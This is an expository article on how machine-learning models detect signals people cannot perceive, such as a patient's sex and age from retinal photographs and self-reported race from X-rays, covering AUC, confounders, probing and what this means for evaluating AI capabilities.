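# Finding model capabilities in channels humans cannot perceive

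## What counts as a signal people cannot perceive

Machine-learning models can draw correct conclusions from data in which people, even trained experts, find nothing. One network identifies a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Another identifies which key a typist pressed from the sound alone, and language models can sometimes identify the writer of an unsigned paragraph. A channel is any route by which information enters or leaves a model, such as pixels, sound, word choice or a list of numbers. A signal is imperceptible if it is present in the channel but people do not pick it up unaided.

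A capability is something a model can do under at least some conditions, whether or not it does it when simply asked. Evaluators, the people who test what AI models can do, can easily miss a capability if none of them can perceive what the model responds to. Much of the evidence and much of the vocabulary come from medical imaging, where hospitals keep both an image and a written record for the same patient.

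### Four ways to miss a signal

Some signals lie outside the range of human senses, so people need an instrument to detect them. For example, many phone cameras register the infrared flash of a television remote control, which the eye cannot see. Biologists call the perceptual world that an organism's senses and body give it its *Umwelt*. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, extends the idea to machines: a bat, a person and a self-driving car can share a place without perceiving the same things in it.

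Other signals are within the range of human senses but too faint, or too thinly spread, for a person to add up. A person can see every pixel of a retinal photograph, yet clinicians know of no feature that separates men's retinas from women's, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. A computer can sum thousands of slight tendencies across an image.

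Some signals are visible to anyone who is told where to look. Technicians put a small letter on a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found such markers among the features that helped a network recognise which hospital an image came from. A radiologist can see the letter but has no reason to study it while looking for pneumonia.

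Finally, people may see every part of a signal but lack the concept that connects the parts. Someone who does not know the offside rule can see all the players and the ball in a football match and still not know why play has stopped. Another spectator could explain the rule, but if a model has formed a concept that no person has, nobody can explain it. Pointing to the right part of the picture does not help either, because the person is already looking at it.

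It is often hard to tell in advance which of these applies. For example, until someone works out what a network responds to in the retina, it is only a guess that the sign is too faint for people to see, and a doctor might be able to learn to spot it quickly.

### Trained classifiers and unplanned abilities

Many of the best-known results come from classifiers that researchers trained for a single label. They give the network thousands of labeled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts it until its outputs match the labels. If the classifier then succeeds on new pictures, the pictures must contain something that correlates with the label, but this is weak evidence about whether any other model extracts the same thing.

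A general model, such as a chatbot that accepts images, differs from a classifier because nobody trained it to identify a person's sex from an image of their retina. If it can, the ability is unplanned, and evaluators of general models need to find such abilities. A classifier's success shows them where it is worth looking.

General models can do much worse than purpose-trained networks on the same task. *LMOD+* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked general models to state the patient's sex from images of the eye, which purpose-trained networks had done well. Eighteen models scored between 49.7% and 51.1%. Ten of those scored exactly 50%, the score a model gets on an evenly split set by giving the same answer every time. Three other models scored zero, which on a two-way question suggests that they returned no usable answer. So the scores may reflect how the models answered as much as what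 they could detect. Most of the models were also small ones with freely available weights, and the table has no score for GPT-4o, the best-known commercial system on the list.

*AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested five large commercial models on a similar question in March 2026, asking each model five times about X-rays of each of 50 broken wrists. The models identified the patient's sex correctly between 43.6% and 64.4% of the time. Always answering "male" would have been right for 56% of the patients, and the best model beat that by the equivalent of about four patients. This is weak evidence either way, and newer models may do better.

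Both studies used a plain question with no worked examples. The models might have done better with more elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show a capability through prompting, examples, tools or further training. But an evaluator who trains a general model heavily on the label has more or less built a classifier, and its success is again evidence about the data.

### What an AUC of 0.97 means

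Classifiers usually output a score, and someone then picks a threshold above which the score counts as "yes". The measure that most of these studies report, the AUC, needs no threshold. The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a graph that engineers used to analyse radar in the 1940s, but *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives a definition that does without the graph. Take a random positive case and a random negative case. The AUC is the probability that the positive one gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

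AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

where s₊ and s₋ are the two scores. The best-known retinal network reached 0.97 for sex, as the review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* reports. Draw 100 random pairs, each with one man and one woman, and on average the network gives the higher "male" score to the man in 97 of them. Guessing gives 50, for an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

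Accuracy is the share of single cases that a model gets right, and it can change while the AUC stays the same. Suppose three men score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for "male", and two women score 0.45 and 0.2. The man scores higher in five of the six man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the model gets four of the five people right, an accuracy of 80%. Now divide every score by 100. The AUC stays at 0.83 because the order does not change. But every score is now below the threshold, so the model classifies everyone as a woman and accuracy drops to 40%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a model for ovarian cancer in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. After such a division, the model would have the same AUC but would steer even the patients at highest risk away from advanced surgery.

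*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested the general model GPT-5.4 on 1,500 chest X-rays, half of them with fluid in the lungs. The model gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each image, and the AUC computed from the two together was 0.836. Yet it answered "present" for only 4.3% of the true cases, about 32 out of 750, and almost never raised a false alarm. Its accuracy works out to 51 or 52%, about the same as guessing. An evaluator who collected only the verdicts would have concluded that the model could not do the task, even though it could rank the images rather well.

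Accuracy can also overstate a model's ability. If 90% of the cases are negative, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. A high AUC may also suggest that a model judges single cases better than it does, because telling which of two people is the man is easier than judging one person alone. A retinal network with an AUC of 0.93 got 86.5% of individual photographs right. For finding a hidden ability, the AUC is the better first measure, provided the evaluator can get scores out of the model.

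### Where the right answers come from

When people can't answer a question by looking, researchers need another source for the answer to score a model. A recorded label is an answer taken from an independent record, such as a patient's sex from their file. Researchers can check the model's guess against it even if nobody can see why the guess is right or wrong.

Many medical labels instead depend on doctors' judgments. Haupt and colleagues used X-ray labels derived from radiologists' reports, so a model that detected fluid the radiologist had missed would be marked wrong. Güler and colleagues used both kinds of label. Age and sex came with each case, while six doctors decided by consensus whether the broken bone had shifted. A model could in principle identify sex more accurately than any of the doctors, but its answers about the bone can at best match their consensus.

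### Right answers for the wrong reason

Even when a trait has a recorded label, a model can detect a confounder instead, meaning another factor that is correlated with the trait. The standard illustration is a pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Ranking the images only by the hospital they came from predicted the pneumonia label with an AUC of 0.861. A network could apply this rule, because a separate network they trained to recognise the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both places.

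The usual check is external validation, which Van Calster and colleagues define as testing a model on people from a different place, period or setting than those in the training data. Internal validation uses new data from the same population. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 internally and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. To find the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as it did internally. When the rates differed tenfold, its internal score rose but the gain did not carry over to Indiana, as one would expect if the network was partly identifying hospitals.

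The networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance at other hospitals. Yet external validation remains fairly rare in clinical prediction, which produces an estimated 10,000 new models a year, according to Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *From bedside to bench*.

Passing this test does not settle the matter either, because a confounder may be present in both places. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age everywhere, so a network that mostly detects age will appear to work in any city. Sometimes a result is absurd enough to suggest a confounder. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, and nobody will believe that knees contain this information. Predicting sex from retinal images is not obviously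 absurd, because men's and women's retinas might well differ, but the clinics and cameras used to photograph them might differ too.

### Encoding and use

A network turns each picture or sentence into long lists of numbers, its internal state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as age from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes age, but it may not use age to produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that a probe can find leftovers from earlier processing that later steps of the computation never use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on language models and found that probes reliably recovered a grammatical property even when the models could not use it for their task.

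An evaluator can't conclude from a successful probe that the model acts on the information the probe finds. The model's internal state can also hold information that its output doesn't reveal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer in cases where the model had made up an answer.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) measured how strongly six medical image models encode age and sex, and how much disease classifiers trained on those models rely on that information. Sharma writes that "encoding does not predict reliance." To measure reliance, Sharma trained a simple disease classifier on a model's internal numbers, removed the directions that carry age and sex, retrained the classifier, and measured how far its AUC fell. On one small glaucoma dataset, probes could explain 65% of the variation in age from one model's numbers and only 34%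 from another's, yet removing age and sex lowered the AUC more for the second model (0.090) than for the first (0.057).

The healthy people in that dataset were younger than the patients, so age was a confounder. Sharma therefore paired each glaucoma patient with a healthy person within two years of their age and repeated the removal. The loss was no longer detectable in the 79 pairs. The classifiers had relied on age because it predicted the diagnosis in these data, but they still detected real signs of glaucoma in the matched pairs. The sample is small, and the matching does not control for the camera or the clinic.

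Sharma's results also show that whether information seems absent can depend on the probe. After the removal, simple probes predicted age no better than chance, which is the usual sign of success. But a small neural network, a slightly more flexible probe, could still predict age from one model's numbers almost exactly as well as before, with an AUC of 0.721 compared with 0.722.

### Tests begin with a name

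All of these methods start from a trait that someone has already named. To test whether a model can detect a patient's sex, for example, a researcher finds that column in the patient file and scores the model's answers against it. Sminchisescu makes a related complaint that tests of machine vision use fixed lists (80 kinds of object in one widely used collection, 1,000 in another), which give the impression that perception can be reduced to a finite set of categories.

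With recorded labels, an evaluator can test for a signal that is out of range, too faint or simply unnoticed, because the trait has a name even if nobody can perceive it in that channel. Someone still has to think of testing the channel for that trait. Doctors recorded their patients' sex long before anyone thought of looking for it in the retina. If people lack the concept itself, there are no labels for it. A model that can distinguish more inputs than its evaluator may then respond to a difference that none of the evaluator's tests cover.

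## Sex, age and blood pressure read from photographs of the retina

Research on heart disease led to the finding that a network can tell men's retinas from women's. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, but a cholesterol test requires a blood sample, and many patients' records lack one. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) asked whether a photograph of the retina could supply some of the missing information. The photograph shows blood vessels directly, so a link with blood pressure was plausible, but Korot, Pontikos and colleagues described a link with sex as "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas" in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*.

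Poplin's team, most of them at Google, trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study of people aged 40 to 69. The other 236,000 or so came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Each photograph came with several recorded labels, and the team trained networks on many labels at once instead of building one for each. One network was trained to predict the yes-or-no traits, sex and smoking. A second was trained to predict the quantities: age, blood pressure, body mass index (BMI) and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects sugar levels over the past few months.

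No doctor estimates a patient's age from the retina, so there was no human score to compare with. The team used the error that one would make by guessing the average for everybody. They also reported R², the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a patient's true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. Guessing the average gives 0 and perfect predictions give 1. The results below are for 12,026 UK Biobank patients whom the team kept out of training, except for HbA1c, which comes from 999 EyePACS patients.

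| Trait | Network | Guessing | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.50 | |
| Current smoker (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.50 | |
| Age (average error, years) | 3.26 | 7.06 | 0.74 |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error, mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (average error, mmHg) | 6.42 | 7.83 | 0.32 |
| BMI (average error) | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c (average error, percentage points) | 1.39 | 1.67 | 0.09 |

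The network predicted sex and age best. Its error for age was less than half that of guessing the average, and the improvement was slightly larger for the EyePACS patients (3.42 years against 8.48). It did moderately well on blood pressure, reducing the error by about a fifth, but its predictions levelled off at a true systolic pressure of about 150 mmHg, so it could hardly separate high pressures from very high ones. Its predictions of BMI and HbA1c were barely better than guessing the average. The HbA1c error fell by a sixth, which looks better than the R² of 0.09 because R² squares the errors and so gives more weight to large ones.

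The team also trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events within five years. It had few events to learn from, and the validation set contained only 150, or 105 after the team removed patients who had already had one before the photograph. The AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.74. Age alone gave 0.66, so a network that can estimate age to within about three years could come close to 0.70 without detecting anything about the heart. SCORE, a European risk calculator, reached 0.72, and adding the network's score did not change that. The intervals are wide, but these results give no evidence that the photograph adds to what the calculator already uses.

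Google announced the journal version in February 2018. Peng (2018) wrote in the post *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* that the heart result approached the accuracy of calculators that need a blood test. That is a fair comparison of AUCs, but Peng does not mention that combining the two methods did not improve the prediction.

### Repeating the result

Poplin and colleagues described their two validation sets as independent, and no patient was in both training and testing. But both sets came from the organisations that had supplied the training photographs, so neither was external validation in the strict sense, which requires a new place or population.

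Google did not share the network either. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues complained that nobody had replicated the result and that eye doctors could only speculate about what the network had detected. Suggestions from the team's colleagues ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. The mascara idea was whimsical but not unreasonable. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method in which an image generator exaggerates one visual attribute at a time and a panel of medical, technical and social experts reviews the results. In photographs of the outside of the eye, the method linked eye makeup to a classifier's predictions of low haemoglobin.

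Dieck and colleagues trained a network on UK Biobank photographs, and it identified sex correctly in 82.9% of cases. Korot and colleagues, using an automated tool that requires no programming, reached an AUC of 0.93, also on UK Biobank data. They then tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London hospital, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the loss was in eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Accuracy in the other eyes was 85.4%. Both sets of patients were British and anonymous, so the team could not rule out that a few people were in both.

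Other groups trained new networks on their own patients, which tests whether the signal exists elsewhere but not whether a network trained on one group of patients works on another. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs from a university eye clinic in Bern, including blurred ones and those of badly diseased eyes. The AUC for sex was 0.80. The average error for age was 6.3 years, almost twice Poplin's, but ages in Bern varied far more (a standard deviation of about 21 years, against 8 in UK Biobank), so guessing the average age for everyone would also have given a much larger error.

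*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study from Singapore, reported an AUC of 0.87 per photograph and 0.94 per person. The dataset held about ten photographs per examination. One would expect a gain of that size if each photograph carries a weak, noisy signal and combining several averages out some of the noise. The gain also means that AUCs per person and per photograph are not comparable.

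The newest study, *The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026), trained seven standard network designs on retinal photographs of 45,247 people in Germany. All seven identified sex with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92, and the best network for age was off by 2.96 years on average. For systolic pressure, the lowest error was 10.78 mmHg, compared with Poplin's 11.35, but R² was about 0.22, well below Poplin's 0.36. The lower error is not an improvement in prediction, because blood pressure varied less among the Germans and guessing the average was already closer to the truth.

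None of these networks matched 0.97. Poplin and colleagues trained on about 1.8 million photographs, roughly ten times as many as any of the others, and averaged the outputs of ten networks, which may account for the difference. But networks can recover sex and age from retinal photographs taken in several countries and with several kinds of camera.

Models can also predict sex and age from images of the front of the eye. Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025) used 557,468 images from 20,542 patients at Moorfields and its branches in *Investigating the capability of deep learning models*. The AUC for sex was 0.88 from the reflection of a pattern of rings on the cornea, 0.81 from ordinary photographs and 0.73 from cross-sectional scans. Errors for age ranged from 5.1 to 6.2 years. All the images came from one type of machine, and the team did no external validation. Balal and colleagues suggest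 that the ordinary photographs may have done better than the scans partly because they also show the upper eyelid. People might be able to use the eyelid too.

Balal and colleagues cite Poplin's result as "97% accuracy", which is a common mistake. The 0.97 is an AUC, and accuracy on single photographs would normally be lower.

### Where the heat maps point

Peng also announced that the team had "opened the 'black box'" by making attention maps. They used a network with an extra layer that assigns a weight to each part of the image. The weights form a heat map over the photograph, showing which parts counted most. Three eye doctors examined 100 maps for each trait, in shuffled order and without knowing what the maps were meant to explain, and ticked the structures they saw highlighted. For sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye,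 and 71% highlighted the blood vessels. For systolic pressure, 98% highlighted the vessels. For BMI, 99% highlighted nothing specific.

The team trained separate, weaker networks to draw these maps, rather than using the larger network that scored 0.97. According to the supplement to *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018), the weaker networks had four layers of filters and a grid of 73 by 73 weights, stretched over an image 587 pixels wide. Such a map can suggest where a signal lies, but the larger network may have relied on something else.

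Korot's network predicted sex with 69.4% accuracy in eyes with foveal disease and 85.4% in the others, which suggests that it used the fovea. The disease was no more common in one sex than the other. However, the study's heat maps highlighted the optic disc and the main vessels. An eye with a damaged fovea may also have damage elsewhere, so the drop in accuracy does not prove that the network needed the fovea.

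A more direct check is to cover part of the image. Dieck and colleagues moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula (the region around the fovea) did so in about half. Munk and colleagues sorted 260 predictions by whether the disc and the macula were visible. The network was right in 145 of the 206 cases where they were visible and in 25 of the 54 where they were not.

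Munk and colleagues concluded that the network could do no better than chance without those structures. But they had only 54 photographs, too few to rule out a true accuracy of up to about 60%. Betzler and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.69 on 649 photographs with the optic disc out of the frame. Korot and colleagues' network was right 77.0% of the time on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the important structures were not clear enough to examine. Much of the signal seems to lie at or near the disc, and some lies elsewhere.

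Even a heat map that highlights the right place does not identify the feature the network used there. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify sex on 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic damage. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease, so that the networks could not easily use those as substitutes for sex. The AUC was 0.72 for one network and 0.75 for another that had first learned the task on healthy eyes. The heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men.

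The team hypothesised from this that diabetes damages men's and women's retinas differently, with women more prone to swelling at the macula. They add that the maps cannot show whether the networks detected damage or some ordinary difference in the same place. The split may have little to do with diabetes, because an earlier paper by the same group cited a more interpretable network that drew most of its evidence for "female" from the macula and most of its evidence for "male" from the disc.

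### From heat maps to features that people can learn

That earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), is the most thorough attempt to find out how male and female retinas differ. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues treated the pictures drawn from a network as a source of ideas, not as an explanation, and accepted an idea only if it passed tests on photographs not used to train the network.

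They began by training a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, a very small set for this research. Its AUC was 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. As a control, they trained a network of the same design on shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance.

Next the team made heat maps and also had an algorithm alter photographs step by step so that the network's output for "male" or "female" rose as far as possible. In the "male" versions, thick tubes like blood vessels appeared, and the optic disc became sharper and stood out more. From these impressions the team wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, for example that men have a larger disc, a darker ring around it, or more branches in their retinal vessels.

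They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and kept nine that showed a significant difference in the expected direction. In their table a tenth, the vessel coverage of the macula, also passes the usual significance threshold, but they did not retest it. They then measured the nine again in 400 more photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five differences were still significant: men's retinas had more branching points, more branches, a greater total length of vessels, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter and a darker ring around the disc.

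The differences were much smaller the second time. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For the number of branches, d fell from 1.07 in the first test to 0.27 in the second. Such shrinkage is normal when researchers pick the largest effects from a small sample, and it shows why the second test was necessary. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, d converts directly into an AUC:

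AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The five verified features have d between 0.19 and 0.30, or AUCs between 0.55 and 0.58. Nobody could identify a person's sex from any one of them with much success.

Finally, the team tried to teach the features to people. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing a man's retina and a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither distinguishable from guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On a second test of 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

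The ophthalmologists' scores rose by 14 percentage points. This improvement has a d of 2.63, which is enormous by the standards of psychology, because the participants' scores were close together, although they did not become good at the task. Scores had been higher during practice, at 74% for the ophthalmologists and 80% for the others, so some of the benefit may have depended on the feedback. An AUC measures how often the man is correctly chosen from a pair, so a score of 66% corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. The trained observers did about as well as the network that had inspired the hypotheses did on the public photographs, and a little worse than it did on the Vancouver ones.

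Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to require long experience. Novices did as well as the professionals once someone had explained a simple distinguishing feature. People can likewise see part of the retinal signal after someone tells them where to look.

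The measurements show that men's and women's retinas differ in these five ways, but the team did not test whether the network uses the differences, for instance by changing only the darkness of the ring and checking the output. The evidence about vessels is also mixed. Roa and colleagues measured vessel density near the optic disc in more than 28,000 images and found it slightly higher in women. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found no significant sex difference in the density of blood flow at the macula, and cites earlier studies with results in both directions. These studies measured different things in different parts of the retina, so they do not refute the Vancouver result, but it is not yet safe to say that men generally have more vessels.

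### Features chosen by people

Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan instead measured features that eye doctors already had names for, such as the angles of the main vessels, how oval the optic disc is, and the colour of the retina at several points. They combined the measurements in a weighted sum, with a penalty on large weights. The women's discs were more oval than the men's, their vessels were closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc had a greener tint.

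In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) give the results as accuracies of 77.9% in adults in their twenties and 80.4% in people over 40. But they state in their methods section that they measured accuracy by AUC, and both Dieck and Korot cite the first figure as an AUC. So the fair comparison is between an AUC of 0.78 or 0.80 and Poplin's 0.97.

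Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's first study tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for multiple tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. This objection applies more to the list of features than to the combined score, which Yamashita's group cross-validated by scoring eyes left out of the fitting.

The group's work with children is some of the better evidence that the signal is biological. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) followed 109 schoolchildren from an average age of 8.5 to 11.5. The accuracy of judging their sex from the photographs rose from 56.3% to 73.1%. A sex difference that grows as puberty begins is hard to attribute to the camera or the clinic.

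For the 2026 study, the group used photographs of 1,653 healthy right eyes from the island of Kumejima. They used 42 measurements to score each eye on a "fundus sex index" from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group, so the two groups overlapped considerably. An earlier study of the same population, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, had found that more masculine retinas tend to belong to longer eyeballs in both men and women. The index may therefore partly reflect eye size.

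In the 2026 results, sex confounded the link between smoking and the index. Smokers had a much more masculine index than non-smokers (0.39 against 0.57), but about 70% of the men smoked and only 15% of the women did, and the difference disappeared within each sex. Poplin's AUC of 0.71 for smoking may partly reflect the same effect, because a network that detects sex and age can use both to predict who smokes. The preprint does not report smoking results separately for men and women.

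Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had a slightly more feminine index than other women, and Yamashita and colleagues speculate about the role of hormones. This result is weak because only 27 of the women had diabetes, and when the team put sex, age and the illnesses into one analysis, only sex remained significant.

### The part nobody has explained

People who have learned Delavari's features score about 0.66, Yamashita's measurements reach about 0.80, and networks reach 0.90 to 0.97. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much is missing. If features are independent of one another, their effect sizes combine as

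d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

If Delavari's five features were independent, together they would have a d of 0.55, or an AUC of 0.65, almost exactly what the trained observers scored. But four of the five describe the same tree of vessels, so they must overlap heavily. Reaching an AUC of 0.97, which corresponds to a d of about 2.7, would take more than 100 independent features as strong as these. Reaching the German networks' 0.92 would take more than 60.

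So the networks either add up very many slight differences or use stronger ones that people have not found. Ipek Oruc, who led the Vancouver research, thinks the trained observers' modest score suggests that more differences remain to be discovered, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health at her university. Retinal thickness is one candidate, because women's retinas are thinner at the macula, even after adjustment for the length of the eye. Munk's network did better on three-dimensional scans, which show thickness directly, than on photographs (0.90 against 0.80). Thickness might also affect the colour or brightness of a flat photograph, but this is a guess.

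Dieck and colleagues ruled out the idea that the network identifies women by a pattern their X chromosomes leave in the retina. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a fine patchwork that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. A network that relied on the patchwork should not classify them as female, but this one did so for 33 of 36 photographs. The team also gave 210 people an online lesson in judging the angles between vessels, and they scored only 54% on average in the test that followed.

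There may be no single explanation. Before training, Dieck and colleagues evened out the colour and contrast of their photographs. This removed most of the colour difference that Yamashita had measured, but their network still got 82.9% right. Its predictions for raw photographs overlapped little with its predictions for evened-out ones. Networks trained on differently prepared images may rely on different mixtures of cues, in which case explaining one network's score would not explain another's.

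## Patient race read from X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied networks that look for disease in chest X-rays. The networks wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often when the patients were Black, Hispanic, female or young. The networks had received only the images, and radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not reveal race. The unequal errors therefore led researchers to ask whether a network can identify a patient's race from an X-ray.

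Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) suspected that networks could recognise race directly. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, they trained standard networks to predict race from images of several parts of the body. The table gives the AUC for new patients from the same source and, where the team tested them, for patients from other hospitals.

| Images | Patients | Same source | Other hospitals |
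|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (three collections) | 208,991 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 | |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | |

For chest X-rays, the networks had to distinguish Asian, Black and white patients, each from the other two groups. For the other images, they had to distinguish Black patients from white ones. The result for hands is the least certain, because the test set had only about 140 people and the article also gives the score as 0.91. The networks still performed well on chest X-rays from other hospitals, but those hospitals were all in the United States, so a practice common to American hospitals could have helped the networks at all of them.

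The label was each patient's self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues stress that race is a social, political and legal category, and that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. So there is no reason to expect a single physical sign of race. A network could predict the label well by combining average differences in bodies, illnesses and medical care, all of which can correlate with a social category.

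The article states that radiologists cannot do this task but does not test them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a later test in which three radiologists with over ten years' experience judged the race, sex and age of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The team concluded that its model encoded such traits "beyond human levels", but the team had deliberately given the radiologists no practice. People learned to see part of the difference between male and female retinas in about 15 minutes, so the scores of radiologists who had not practised this task do not show that nobody could learn to see race in an X-ray.

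### Testing the obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues listed possible explanations and tested each in one or both of two ways. They tried to predict race from the suspected factor alone, or they removed the factor from the images or held it constant, then checked whether a network could still predict race.

Weight for height is not the main source of the networks' ability to predict race. BMI alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar BMI. Differences in where people carry fat and muscle could still contribute, because BMI does not measure them and an X-ray shows the outline of the body and how much tissue the beam passed through. On mammograms, breast density gave an AUC of 0.54, or 0.61 together with age, so density explains little of the network's 0.81.

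Some diseases are more common among Black Americans, so a network might detect the disease and infer the race. But the recorded diagnoses predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, and the network identified Black patients about as well in X-rays with no recorded abnormality (0.95) as in the full set (0.94). Labelled disease therefore cannot be the main source of the signal. However, a network trained on data with equal rates of disease in each group scored only 0.75, a figure the article lists without discussing. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which might account for the drop, but disease might also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

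Black Americans have denser bones on average than white Americans, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The team capped the brightness of the images at 60% and trained new networks, which still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.945 in two collections. The networks are therefore unlikely to depend on bone brightness to identify race. But the outlines of bones can survive such a cap, and the team could not check how much bone remained visible.

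The team also considered whether the stress of living with discrimination leaves traces in the body. If such damage builds up over a lifetime, race should be easier to detect in older patients, but the networks did equally well at all ages. The team then combined age, sex, disease and body build in one model, which reached only 0.65. This tests only the information in the records, and an image contains far more about a person's body.

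To locate the signal, the team divided each chest X-ray into nine equal squares and trained networks on images with one square blacked out. The AUC for white patients against the others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. So the networks did not depend on the letter markers that technicians place in a corner, or on any other single spot. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same article, also give the scores of networks that saw only one square:

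| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The signal is widespread but stronger near the top of the chest. Both versions of the article claim that one square was nearly as good as the whole image in most cases, which is fair for the top row, but the middle row is clearly worse and the bottom centre is not far above guessing. Networks did better on images without the lungs than on the lungs alone, and best on the whole image.

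The most surprising results came from training and testing networks on images filtered to different degrees. Low-pass filtering removes fine detail and leaves a blur, while high-pass filtering removes broad areas of light and dark and leaves edges and texture. Blurring seriously reduced performance only when it was extreme. After strong high-pass filtering, the networks still did well on images in which the radiologists on the team could not see any anatomy or even tell that they were looking at X-rays.

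The signal is therefore not confined to fine texture or to broad shading. The networks may still have used anatomy, because a filtered image that looks uniformly grey to a person can contain faint edges of ribs or collarbones, which a computer can amplify.

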